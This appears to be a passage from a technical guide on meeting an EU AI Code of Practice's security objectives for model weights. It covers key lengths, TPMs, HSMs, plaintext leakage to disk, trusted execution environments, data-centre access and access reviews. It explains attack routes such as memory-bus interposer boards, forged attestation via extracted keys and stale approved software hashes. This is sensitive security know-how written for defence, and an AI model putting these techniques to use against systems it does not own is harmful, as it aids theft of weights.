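| RSA, 3,072 bits | 128 bits | No |
| RSA, 15,360 bits | 256 bits | No |
| Elliptic curve, 256 to 383 bits | 128 bits | No |
| Elliptic curve, 384 to 511 bits | 192 bits | No |
| Elliptic curve, 512 bits or more | 256 bits | No |
| ML-KEM-512 | Comparable to AES-128 | Yes |
| ML-KEM-768 | Comparable to AES-192 | Yes |
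| ML-KEM-1024 | Comparable to AES-256 | Yes |

ML-KEM is a post-quantum method, designed to withstand quantum computers. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, an online reference, lists the same key sizes for the older methods alongside AES-256, based on NIST's 2020 edition, so those ratings do not depend on a draft.

On a lenient reading of the Code, only the length of the encryption key counts, so a TLS connection that uses AES-256 would pass regardless of how the machines agreed on the key. On a strict reading, every step has to provide 256 bits of security, and a connection that starts with a common 256-bit elliptic curve would fail because the curve provides only about 128.

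The wording favours the strict reading, because the drafters wrote "security", which has an established technical meaning, and not "key". But conventional computers already cannot break 128-bit security. A machine performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 10 trillion years to perform 2^128 operations. NIST's 2024 draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* discusses moving US government systems from 112 to 128 bits, so the strict reading would require a far higher level than the one those systems are still moving to. A Signatory could reasonably argue that the extra bits prevent no attack by anyone covered by its Security Goal.

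Quantum computers weaken that argument. NIST places all the RSA and elliptic-curve methods below its lowest post-quantum category, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break them with relatively few resources. No such machine is publicly known to exist, but an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later, and NIST advises organisations to assume that this happens. A 521-bit curve would meet the Code's numerical requirement but would not protect recorded traffic from such a machine. An ML-KEM-1024 exchange adds only about 3 KB to a connection, so there is little to gain from taking the risk, even though a model recorded today may be worse than a free download by the time anyone can decrypt it.

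A Signatory that wants to meet the strict reading has several options:

- **ML-KEM-1024 followed by AES-256.** The company can combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve in case researchers find a flaw in the newer method. It has to check the settings, because the combination that many browsers and servers use by default contains ML-KEM-768.
- **A 521-bit curve followed by AES-256.** Older equipment is more likely to support this, but it leaves recorded traffic open to a future quantum computer.
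- **AES-256 keys installed in advance.** The machines then need no key exchange, but staff have to deliver and replace the keys securely.
- **Encrypted drives.** The example file fits on one drive, and the key travels separately by one of the other methods.

Envelope encryption makes the task much smaller. If the storage service sends the file in its encrypted form, AES-256 protects the weights however weak the connection is. Only the connections that carry data keys need a 256-bit exchange, and the company controls both ends of them. This advantage is lost if the sender decrypts the file first, as a server with only whole-disk encryption does. An engineer can test a key connection with a client that offers only weaker methods, which the key service should refuse.

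*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable state attackers, goes further. It calls for two network encryptors from different suppliers on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Transfers of weights above a set bandwidth limit would have to go on encrypted physical media. The draft lists as an open question whether long-distance links can be secured against such attackers at all.

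### How a TPM ties a key to a machine

A TPM is far too slow to encrypt 2 TB of weights, so it protects only a short key. Whether it releases the key depends on how the machine booted.

While the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a hash of the next piece and sends it to the TPM before running it. The TPM keeps the results in registers that no program can set to a value of its choice. A program can only extend a register:

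new value = hash(old value followed by hash of the next piece)

The final value depends on every piece of startup software and on their order. An attacker who replaces the operating system cannot restore the approved value, because only restarting the machine clears the registers.

To seal a key, the machine passes it to the TPM with the register values required for its release. The TPM encrypts the key under a secret that never leaves the TPM, and the machine saves the encrypted key on its disk. When the machine next starts, the TPM decrypts the key only if the registers match those values.

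A thief who takes only the drive lacks the TPM needed to unlock it. If they take the whole server and start it from a USB stick, the TPM's registers hold the wrong values, so it withholds the key. If they start the server normally, the TPM releases the key, but they still need to get past the login or exploit a flaw in the approved software. When the TPM is a separate chip, researchers have read keys off the wires between it and the processor. An encrypted session between the two prevents this, but not every system uses one.

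Sealing also adds work to firmware updates. An update changes the register values, so engineers have to seal the key to the new values before installing the update, or the machine can no longer decrypt the weights.

A company could follow the Code's instruction to use a TPM and still miss its 256-bit requirement, read strictly. A TPM protects sealed keys with its own storage key, which is a 128-bit AES key under common default settings. By NIST's weakest-link rule, a 256-bit key sealed this way provides 128 bits of security. To meet the requirement, the company would need hardware and settings that support AES-256 throughout.

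### Why large fleets use hardware security modules and key services

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated, tamper-resistant device that stores many keys and performs cryptographic operations internally. Applications send it a wrapped data key and get back the unwrapped key, while the master key stays inside. Cloud companies rent out the same function as a key service, with policies linked to the customer's accounts. NIST says organisations should restrict plaintext keys to physically protected containers, which include HSMs.

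The main problem with TPMs in a large fleet is that the security team can't centrally revoke a machine's access to the weights. Each of the 500 serving machines would need its own sealed key, which would let it decrypt the weights without contacting a central service. With a key service, the team could refuse machine 212's next request if it suspected that an attacker had taken over that machine. The service also logs every request from every machine.

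| Key storage | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TPM in each machine | Stolen drives; machines that start with altered software | An intruder who gains administrator rights after startup; no central way to withdraw a key |
| HSMs run by the company | Theft of the master key, even by staff who administer the servers around it | Requests from any account or machine that the policy allows; mistakes in the policy |
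| Cloud key service | Stolen drives and leaked storage; no hardware for the company to run | Takeover of a cloud account that can change the policy; some dependence on the provider's staff |
| HSM or key service, with a TPM proving each machine's identity | All the attacks in the first row, with central control and logging | An approved machine that an attacker takes over while it is running |

Some cloud services let a customer keep the master key in its own HSM outside the cloud. The provider must then request each unwrapping, and the customer can cut off access by refusing. This does not hide the weights from a provider whose machines run the model, because those machines receive the data key and hold the weights in plaintext.

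Managing keys centrally also creates a single point of failure. If the key service goes down, no machine can load the model, and if the company loses the master key, it can no longer decrypt any of the 101 versions. The company needs a second HSM at another site and a tested recovery procedure. Companies often split the recovery key among, for instance, five people, any three of whom can restore it together.

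### A worked replacement for the TPM measure

A Signatory that keeps its keys in HSMs departs from the listed measure and has to justify the replacement in its Model Report. For the company in the running example, the entry could read:

> Instead of storing encryption keys on a TPM, the measure listed in Appendix 4.2, objective 3, the company keeps its master keys in hardware security modules at two sites. The modules generate the keys, use AES-256 and never export a key in plaintext. Each version of the weights has its own data key. A machine receives a data key only after its TPM has proved its identity and startup state, and only for versions that the policy assigns to it. Connections that carry data keys accept only ML-KEM-1024 and AES-256, and two people from different teams must approve each policy change. The company chose this replacement because it runs 500 serving machines and updates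 or replaces some of them every week. Keys sealed to individual machines would remain usable on a machine that an attacker had taken over, and the company could not withdraw them centrally. The Security Goal names criminal groups and individual insiders. Under the replacement, anyone who copies a stored file, steals a drive or records network traffic obtains only encrypted weights and a wrapped key that only the modules can open, and no single administrator of the storage system or the modules can obtain plaintext weights. An attacker with administrator rights on a serving machine could still copy the data key from memory while the machine loads the model. The listed measure has the same weakness, which the controls under objectives 4 and 5 address. The supporting evidence is the modules' validation certificates, the current policy, request logs for the past 90 days, and a test in which staff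 with full storage rights tried and failed to decrypt a copy.

The paragraph on the objective matters most, because a claim that HSMs are standard in the industry would not show that they prevent unauthorised access. The attackers named in the Security Goal also matter. If they included a state that could recruit two employees, the two-approver rule would no longer be enough, and the company would have to describe a stronger control.

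The entry is also specific enough for the AI Office to check, because an inspector can ask to see a policy change and look for two names from different teams. "Strict access controls" would be too vague to check this way.

### How plaintext reaches a disk

Under objective 4, a Signatory may decrypt weights only into non-persistent memory, such as a server's main memory or an AI chip's memory. Even if the loading program follows this rule, plaintext weights can still end up on a disk because other software on the machine copies memory there.

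The data key needs even more care than the weights. When memory runs short, an operating system moves little-used sections of it, often only 4 KB each, to a disk area called swap. One section can hold the whole data key but only a tiny fraction of the 2 TB of weights. The loading program should mark the key's memory as unswappable and overwrite the key as soon as decryption ends.

The best test is to load a dummy model that contains a known pattern and is encrypted under a known test key, then search the disk for the pattern and the key.

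| Route to disk | How it happens | Prevention | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap and hibernation | The system moves memory to disk when it runs short or goes to sleep | Turn both off on machines that load weights | Load the dummy model, fill the remaining memory, then search the swap area |
| Crash dumps | The system saves memory after a failure so that engineers can find the cause | Turn dumps off, or exclude the weights and keys and encrypt the rest | Crash a test machine on purpose, decompress the dump and search it |
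| Local caches | A loading or conversion tool saves a decrypted copy to make the next start faster | Cache only the encrypted file; make other folders read-only for the tool | Record every file that the machine writes during loading, and compare free disk space before and after |
| Checkpoint writes | The training program saves plaintext, and a later job encrypts it | Encrypt in memory before the first write | Stop a training run in the middle of a save and inspect the unfinished file |

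Of the ways plaintext weights can reach disk, checkpoint writes are the easiest to miss, because the program is supposed to save them there. A job that encrypts new checkpoints every ten minutes leaves each one readable for up to ten minutes, or longer if the job fails. Deleting the plaintext afterwards may not remove it from the drive.

Some temporary storage looks like memory but is not. On Linux, a common type of temporary folder keeps its files in memory but can move them to swap. A snapshot of a running virtual machine can also save the machine's entire memory. Some servers have memory modules that keep their contents without power, which the Code's wording rules out.

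The searches can miss plaintext. If a tool converts the weights from 16 to 8 bits, the pattern in the dummy model changes, so testers also need to search for its converted form. On a server with whole-disk encryption, they have to search from inside the running system, because if they remove the drive and read it elsewhere, everything looks encrypted, including a plaintext copy that any logged-in administrator could open.

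It is debatable whether encrypted swap complies with objective 4. If the machine creates a new random key for its swap area at each start and never saves it, the contents become unreadable when the power goes off, as with ordinary memory. A Signatory could argue that this is an equivalent measure. That argument is much weaker for a plaintext copy on an encrypted drive that unlocks at every start, because the copy survives a shutdown and an intruder on the machine can read it.

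### An intruder with a valid account

Encryption does not stop an attacker who uses an account authorized to decrypt. Suppose an attacker steals the credentials of the service that deploys the model and requests the data key for the finished version. The key service returns the key because the request satisfies the policy. The attacker can then decrypt all 2 TB of weights without breaking the cipher.

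The rules for releasing keys can make this harder. If the policy requires an approved machine as well as a valid account, an attacker can't use stolen credentials to get a key from their own laptop. The company can also have a second person confirm every request made by an employee rather than a deployment system, and compare the number of keys released with the number of machines that started. If 500 machines restart and the log shows 501 releases, someone should investigate the extra release immediately.

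The accounts that can edit the policy need at least as much protection, because an intruder who controls one can approve their own machine. Policy changes should alert people outside the team that makes them.

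## Protecting weights while the model runs

A processor can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so each of the 500 serving machines in the running example has to decrypt all 2 TB of weights and keep them readable in memory while the model runs. Storage encryption doesn't protect these 500 readable copies. A machine's administrator, an intruder with administrator rights or a technician with a probe on the memory could try to copy them.

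In principle, homomorphic encryption avoids the problem, because it lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), the technique is not yet mature enough to run trained AI models at the scale and speed that developers need.

Objective 5 of Appendix 4.2 covers the protection of weights while the model runs. Its listed measure is confidential computing, "as appropriate". Objective 6 covers physical access to the machines.

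### What a trusted execution environment does

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program. If several virtual machines share the server, the hypervisor that divides the hardware among them can read each one's memory. Anyone who controls either layer can copy the weights without touching the model's own software.

A TEE removes that access. The processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that stays inside the chip, blocks reads by the operating system and the hypervisor, and turns off debugging features that would let an outsider watch the program run. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Protecting a whole virtual machine is more convenient because the model's software runs in it almost unchanged, but it also puts an entire operating system, including any flaws, inside the boundary.

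The protection has to come from hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one kernel module (an add-on to the core of the operating system) isolated a program in software, another could disable or bypass that isolation. The measure listed in the *Code of Practice* specifies TEEs that are "hardware-based" and "attested", and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, uses the same two properties to define confidential computing. A company that relies on operating-system permissions alone would therefore have to justify them as a replacement for the listed measure.

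### From startup to the first answer

A confidential serving machine starts with neither the weights nor the key. If machine 212 in the example has just restarted, it goes through these steps:

1. Measured start. The machine hashes its startup software, as it would for a TPM, and also the virtual machine that will run the model.
2. Attestation report. The processor puts the hashes into a report, together with a new public key created inside the TEE, and signs the report. The accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, signs a report of its own.
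3. Check against approved values. A verifier confirms that the signatures lead back to the chip manufacturers and compares the hashes with a list the company has approved.
4. Key release. The key service encrypts the data key under the public key from the report. Only the TEE that made the report holds the matching private key, so the host can pass the message along but can't read it.
5. Loading. The TEE on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator. They cross through a memory area that both chips can reach, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer and which holds only encrypted data.
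6. Running. The accelerator decrypts the weights into its own protected memory, switches off its debugging and measuring features, and begins to answer requests.

The accelerator's signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer builds into the hardware. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private key that the company fuses into each chip during manufacturing and never exposes to software. NVIDIA also runs a service that performs the check in step 3.

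Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two other arrangements. If the accelerator can obtain the key itself, the processor only forwards encrypted data and needs no TEE. If the accelerator has no security features of its own, engineers can attach it to the processor's TEE and block every other program from using it. The weights then travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and the two companies warn that this is not fully secure.

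Accelerators also differ in how they protect their memory. NVIDIA's release notes for one Blackwell configuration describe encryption between the GPU and its external memory chips. The older H100 does not encrypt its memory and relies instead on having the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed wires for an attacker to tap.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the software that a machine started, but it doesn't show whether that software has a flaw. If the approved program mishandles a malformed request, an attacker may be able to take it over and read the weights from inside the boundary. Machines usually attest only once, at startup, so the attestation report also doesn't cover later takeovers.

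The approved program should therefore do very little. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, it only loads and runs a model. It contains no secrets, because anyone who obtained a copy could extract them. It works for many models, so engineers rarely have to change it. They should build it on well-protected machines with as few outside libraries as possible, since malicious code added during the build would run with full access to the weights. Two teams can also build the program separately and compare the results bit by bit, which would expose a tampered build unless the attacker had compromised both teams.

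Old software that remains approved is a less obvious danger. Suppose the company finds a flaw in version 14 of its loading program and installs version 15 everywhere, but forgets to delete version 14's hash from the approved list. An intruder can run version 14 on a machine they control, pass attestation because the hash is still approved, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. To prevent this, engineers must remove a version's hash from the list on the day they retire it.

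A company can test these controls on one machine. Staff start the machine with a single changed byte in the loading program, then with a retired version of the program, then in debugging mode, and confirm each time that the key service refuses to release the key. They then load a dummy model under the approved program and try to find its contents in memory using full administrator rights on the host. A log that shows only successful attestations is much weaker evidence, because a verifier that approves everything would produce the same log.

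### Which accelerators support it

NVIDIA has built confidential computing into three generations of accelerators, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*. The generations differ mainly in how many chips can share one protected environment, which matters because a trillion-parameter model does not fit on one chip. The last column of the table uses each chip's maximum memory, but a real system also needs room for the data from users' conversations.

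| Accelerator | Chips in one protected environment | Encrypted links between chips | Largest version of the example model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 1, or 8 in "Protected PCIe" mode | No | 4-bit: 0.5 TB in 0.64 TB |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 8 | Yes | 8-bit: 1 TB in 1.44 TB |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 8 | Yes | 16-bit, barely: 2 TB in 2.3 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Yes | 16-bit: 2 TB in 20.7 TB |

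In the H100's eight-chip mode, NVIDIA dropped encryption on NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs, to improve performance. The boundary that keeps out the host's software still protects the weights, but parts of the calculation travel between chips in readable form. Blackwell chips have dedicated circuits that encrypt this traffic at close to full speed.

Vendors can announce support for a feature well before the software works. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who had turned on confidential mode with eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear. Someone replied that a later release would add the feature, and a user eventually confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* also requires all GPUs on a host to run in confidential mode and belong to the same protected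 virtual machine, so a company cannot set aside two of them for other work.

VentureBeat described the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. The verifier then has to check dozens of devices and the switches between them as one system, which NVIDIA's engineers presented as a challenge in a June talk at CC Summit (2026).

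### Whether training can run inside a TEE

Even a rack is small for training. Suppose the example model uses all its parameters for each of 10 trillion tokens (word pieces) of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter and token:

6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations

If each of the 72 chips delivered an optimistic 10^16 useful operations per second, the rack would need about 8.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 2.6 years. Developers instead spread such a run over thousands of chips in many racks. Confidential training at that scale would need encrypted traffic between racks and attestation of every machine. It would also have to keep working when machines failed and were replaced.

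NVIDIA says its Rubin system protects models and training data through the entire AI lifecycle, and the CC Summit talk mentions a solution for several machines. Neither is a published example of a frontier training run inside TEEs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the design of confidential training in their paper, but they suggest that developers who train outside a TEE harden the training servers, encrypt the finished weights for inference, and then destroy the unencrypted copy. Fine-tuning inside a TEE is more realistic, because a smaller job may fit into one protected group of chips.

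### What it costs in speed

The most detailed recent figures come from the vendor, NVIDIA, which published them in July 2026. It tested Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, on B300 hardware with Intel's TDX. It ran the same workloads with confidential mode off and on, with 4 to 256 requests at once.

For requests with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5 percent across the seven load levels, averaging 4.9 percent. With about 8,000 tokens of input, it fell by 1.0 to 3.6 percent, averaging 2.8 percent. Most of the loss occurs because every instruction to the GPU passes through encryption, which slows small pieces of work the most, and because the encrypted link between processor and GPU carries less data per second.

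In the running example, a 7.5 percent loss means the company needs 541 machines to do the work of 500. With a 1 percent loss, it needs 506. The 41 extra machines in the first case could cost tens of millions of dollars, though that is small compared with the cost of the fleet.

These numbers probably make confidential mode look a little better than it is. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and it tuned the inference software for confidential mode before measuring. Both sets of runs used a virtual machine, so a company that now runs its models directly on the hardware would also have to account for the overhead of virtualisation. The results table doesn't show the wait before the first word of an answer. The tested model takes up about 0.4 TB, a fifth of the size of the example.

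Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported similar results in an academic study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). They measured throughput losses of 4 to 8 percent for Llama 2 models on an H100, and the losses shrank as batches and inputs grew. Both studies cover inference, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much confidential computing would slow training, where chips exchange far more data.

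### Designs and running systems

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper sets out principles and a reference design, but it does not report that Anthropic serves its Claude models this way. NVIDIA has published a more concrete blueprint for developers who want to run secret models on a customer's hardware. The developer delivers the model fully encrypted, and the key service releases the key only after the customer's machine has passed attestation. This keeps the weights hidden from the customer and the customer's prompts hidden from the developer.

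Companies already sell some systems of this kind. The AI developer Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted service runs inference in a confidential virtual machine, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere's *Security Model* gives the goal that nobody in the chain, including Cohere, can read a customer's prompts or the responses. Google has announced Gemini models for customers' own premises, with Blackwell's confidential computing to protect both the prompts and the models (IT-Online quotes a Google Cloud executive on this). NVIDIA lists a similar use by Dell and SpaceXAI that protects proprietary weights.

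Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, to NVIDIA GPUs on Google Cloud. NVIDIA presents this as protection for users' data. A system that keeps prompts secret may still load its weights from an unencrypted file, so the same protection can cover weights only if the developer also encrypts them and makes release of the decryption key depend on attestation.

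Cloud companies are at different stages of adopting TEEs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer them on processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven providers that are adopting NVIDIA's version, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, but "adopting" can include planning to deploy it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, said in October 2026 that it "intends" to extend the protection across processors, GPUs and NVLink, starting with selected dedicated machines. Its customers could already bring their own encryption keys, but those protect stored data rather than data in use.

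Most of these products put the weights on someone else's machines, which gives the developer an obvious reason to distrust the operator. A developer that runs its model in its own building has less commercial incentive to use TEEs. But its administrators could still copy the weights, as could an outsider who stole an administrator's password.

### Attacks that need a hand on the hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires the attacker to open the server, place a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket, and control the software on the host. The board for Battering RAM costs about $50, and the set-ups for WireTap and TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 each.

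Memory encryption is the guarantee that fails. To save time, the processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same block. An attacker who monitors the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets from them. The processors also don't check whether a block is the latest one, so a board that alters the traffic can replace a block with an older one.

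WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. This is worse than reading one server's memory because an attacker with such a key can sign a report that falsely identifies an ordinary, unprotected machine as a TEE running approved software. TEE.fail showed that forged reports also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on a genuine TEE in the processor.

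Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't meant to stop attacks through a device on the memory wires. AMD had fixed an earlier memory attack, BadRAM, with a firmware update. A firmware update can't stop Battering RAM, because the board behaves normally while the machine starts and only interferes afterwards. A lasting fix probably needs new processors with a different kind of memory encryption, which would reduce speed or available memory.

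NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* similarly lists physical attack and side channels (leaks through clues such as timing) among the threats its design does not protect against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention cold-boot attacks, in which someone cools memory modules so that they briefly keep their contents after losing power, then reads them elsewhere. They treat this as a hardware flaw that the designer of an inference system can do little about.

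### Why objectives 5 and 6 need each other

A TEE stops a remote intruder with administrator rights but may fail against a technician with physical access and a $50 board. A Signatory that counts on its TEEs to prevent unauthorised access during use is therefore also relying on physical security, such as locked doors that keep strangers away from the hardware, even if its Model Report lists TEEs and physical security separately.

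Guarding the company's own machines is not enough to prevent forged reports, because an attacker could buy a server with the same type of processor, extract its attestation key, and send a forged report to the company's key service over the network. The signature would be valid because the key is genuine. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor that reports the right software, it will send the data key to the attacker.

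The company can remedy this by making the key service check which machine is requesting the key. Each processor has its own identity, and the company can accept only the identities in its device registry. An attacker then has to extract the key from one of the 500 registered machines, which are all behind the locked doors. The attacker also needs the encrypted file, but might already have it if it leaked from storage.

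### Physical access in an owned data centre

The measure for objective 6 limits entry to "required personnel only", which excludes senior managers and engineers who can work remotely. A data centre also needs some people who don't work on AI, such as electricians, cooling technicians and cleaners, so operators usually separate the areas. An electrician can enter the power room alone but needs an escort in the hall that holds the serving machines, and nobody opens a rack without a work order for that rack.

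A badge alone is weak protection at the entrance to the hall, because people lend badges and hold doors open for each other. Many data centres use a small lobby with two doors that admits one person at a time and also checks a fingerprint or PIN. The system should record exits as well as entries, so the security team can tell who was inside at any moment. Access permissions should expire on a set date, or on the day someone leaves the company if that comes first.

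The objective also covers "other sensitive working environments". For the company in the example, these would include the store room for failed drives, the repair bench, the loading dock where new servers wait before installation, and any office from which staff can access the weights. The loading dock tends to get too little attention, even though someone who alters a server before the company first registers it doesn't need to break into the hall later.

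### What inspectors should look for

The Code calls for regular inspections "for unauthorised personnel or devices". An inspector walking the aisles can spot a stranger, an unknown USB stick or a small computer plugged into a network switch, but not a board under a memory module inside a closed case.

Opening every case takes too long, and random sampling often misses an altered machine. If inspectors open 25 randomly chosen machines out of 500 each month, a single altered machine has a 95 percent chance of escaping each inspection and a 54 percent chance (0.95^12) of escaping all twelve in a year.

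Seals and sensors work better because staff can check all 500 machines. A numbered seal across the case shows whether someone has opened it, and a switch under the lid can report an opening immediately. An attacker also normally has to shut a server down to remove its memory modules. If machine 212 goes offline without a work order, the key service can refuse its next request until someone has opened the case, compared the inside with a photograph of an untouched machine and signed the record.

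Inspection intervals should be based on how long an attack takes. Someone who has already installed a board may need only hours to extract what they want, so a quarterly inspection would mostly discover thefts after they had happened. Prevention therefore depends on the lid alarm, and inspections confirm that the alarms and seals still work.

Appendix 4.5 adds frequent red-teaming of physical access, again "as appropriate". Testers might follow an employee through a door, arrive in a courier's uniform or attach a harmless device to a spare server. The useful results are how far the testers got and how long the device went undetected.

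### Physical access in a rented data centre

Objective 6 also applies to rented machines, but renting changes what a Signatory can do itself. A Signatory that puts its own servers in a leased cage can fit its own locks, cameras and seals, and only the building's staff remain outside its control. A Signatory that rents servers from a cloud company may not know which rack its model runs in, and the provider may not let customers into the data hall.

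The provider's technicians then need physical access to the machines, but the customer wants to keep them away from the weights. Software controls can restrict their logins. CoreWeave lets customers approve each occasion on which its staff access a server, and ends the access when the work ends. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to give its operators no access to customers' data, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a review by the security firm NCC Group that checked the claim. Neither control stops a technician from pulling out a memory module, which doesn't require logging in.

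A Signatory that rents a data centre uses a TEE because it doesn't want to trust the provider, but the TEE protects the weights only as long as the provider keeps its own staff and visitors from tampering with the hardware. NVIDIA's threat model likewise allows the platform operator no access to unencrypted weights but excludes physical attacks, which the operator is in the best position to carry out.

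The contract has to fill this gap. A Signatory can ask for:

- dedicated machines in a locked cage, with a list of their processor identities for the key service
- a record of each entry to the cage, with the name and the reason, within a day
- two technicians for any work that involves opening a case
- the right to send its own inspectors at short notice
- destruction of failed drives on site

A large developer can probably get these terms, because it rents whole buildings. A smaller developer may have to accept the provider's standard audit certificate, which shows that an auditor examined the access controls in the past year but usually contains nothing about particular racks. The smaller developer would have to explain in its Model Report why the certificate is enough evidence of protection against the attackers in its Security Goal.

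### When a Signatory could leave TEEs out

The Code defines a measure as "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a developer could make several arguments for omitting TEEs. The best one applies to large training runs. No vendor has shown confidential training across thousands of chips, and a developer that trains in its own building can keep administrators off the machines by other means. For example, it might allow no interactive logins during a run, accept only signed software that two people have approved, and block almost all outgoing traffic. It could then argue that it meets the objective without the listed measure.

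The argument is weaker for older hardware. A company with a fleet of H100s can run the 4-bit example model inside one eight-chip group, but the links between the chips remain unencrypted. The 16-bit model needs more chips than that mode covers. The company could justify using ordinary servers for now, as long as it names a date for replacing them. The arrival of B300s will largely remove the technical obstacle.

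An argument from the Security Goal is unlikely to work, because Measure 6.1 requires every Security Goal to include insider threats, and server administrators are typical insiders. The company would have to show that other controls stop its administrators from reading memory. It could do so if nobody, including the cloud provider's staff, holds administrator rights on a running machine. A policy that forbids administrators to read memory would not be enough.

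Lost throughput is no better a reason to omit the protection. By NVIDIA's figures the loss is a few percent, and even if it were twice as high, it would be hard to call the measure unsuitable for a model with systemic risk. Omission is hardest to justify for inference on rented Blackwell or Rubin machines, because the hardware supports confidential mode, the provider's staff are a plausible route to the weights, and several developers already sell products that work this way.

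How far TEEs count as best practice in 2026 is open to dispute. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked deploying confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and co-wrote the design with Anthropic. The ranking suggests that experts consider confidential computing important and that many developers have yet to install it. A Signatory could cite the limited adoption in its defence, but it would have to expect the AI Office to cite the technology's importance and the Code's recital that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art. The online essay *Private AI clouds are the future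 of inference* forecasts about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch confidential inference services by mid-2027. If they do, a competitor with the same hardware will find it very hard to justify not using confidential computing.

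## Deciding which people and software may reach the weights

Encryption, TEEs and locked doors don't stop an engineer who misuses their access, or an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account. Two objectives in Appendix 4.3 of the *Code of Practice* address this. Under objective 1, a Signatory prevents unnecessary access by explicitly authorising "only required software and persons", enforcing this with multi-factor authentication and checking it at least every six months. Under objective 4, it limits how many people have "non-hardened" access, though the Code doesn't specify a number.

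### What each kind of access allows

People inside a developer reach the weights in four main ways, which differ in how much they could take away.

| Kind of access | Example | What the person could take | Non-hardened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the raw file | A storage engineer opens a damaged checkpoint to repair it | All 2 TB, with an ordinary copy command | Yes |
| Running code beside the weights | A researcher's own training program loads the model into memory | All 2 TB, if the program can write to a place the researcher can reach | Yes, unless the machine restricts where the program can send data |
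| Using a research interface | A researcher sends prompts and gets back activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates | Depends on the operations on offer | Only if users can add operations or take unlimited output |
| Querying the model | A tester types questions into an internal chat tool | The model's answers | No, if the tool limits the rate of output |

The last column is an interpretation, because Appendix 4.3 gives output rate limiting as an example of hardening but doesn't say when an interface counts as hardened. A workable test is whether someone could extract the complete weights within days by using the interface as intended. Even an interface labelled a "research interface" could fail this test. If one of its functions returns the weights of a single layer, a user can call it once per layer and collect the whole model.

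Appendix 4.3 concerns weights "while in use", so a Signatory could argue that opening a stored file belongs under Appendix 4.2 and leave its storage engineers, who have the most dangerous access, out of the count.

The Code also limits how far a developer can restrict access. Under Appendix 3.4, the teams that evaluate a model for systemic risk must have adequate access to it, including, where appropriate, its activations and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. A well-designed research interface can provide much of this without exposing the weight file.

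### Granting access for a task

A developer should start by listing roles and the weakest access each one needs. Someone who studies how the model works internally needs activations. Someone who fine-tunes it needs to change the weights but not see them, so they can send data and settings to a training service that loads the model. Few tasks require the raw file, but examples include repairing a damaged checkpoint and converting the model for new hardware before an automated tool exists.

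Even the engineers who do these tasks need the file on only a few days a year, and they should have no access to it the rest of the time. When a task comes up, an engineer requests access to one version on one machine for perhaps four hours, and the access system revokes it when the time runs out.

Appendix 4.3 does not require a second person's approval, but requiring it for raw reads makes sense because a single read can leak the whole model. The approver should come from another team and see the reason, the version and the machine before deciding. An intruder then needs to control two accounts. The rule doesn't stop two employees who work together, and the approver can't see what the engineer does afterwards, so the session should run on a machine that cannot send large files elsewhere. The company also needs an approver on call at night, or engineers will ask for permanent access in case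 a training run fails then.

Hardware keys are a stronger second factor for login than codes sent to a phone, because an attacker can trick someone into typing a code into a fake login page. With either method, the computer holds a session token after login that stands in for the password and second factor. Malware that copies this token can often act as the user. A raw read of the weights should therefore require a new touch of the hardware key, even if the engineer is already logged in.

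### A six-monthly review for 1,000 researchers

Suppose the company in the running example employs 1,000 researchers and has never reviewed their access. Its storage system lists 180 accounts that can read the raw weights. According to the logs, only 33 of them did so in the past six months. The review team asks what those reads were for and whether more limited access would have been enough.

| Group | Accounts with raw access | Used it in six months | Keep it | Reason |
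|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | 24 | 9 | 6 | Two people on each of three daily shifts repair damaged checkpoints |
| Conversion engineers | 16 | 5 | 2 | New hardware sometimes arrives before the automated tool supports it |
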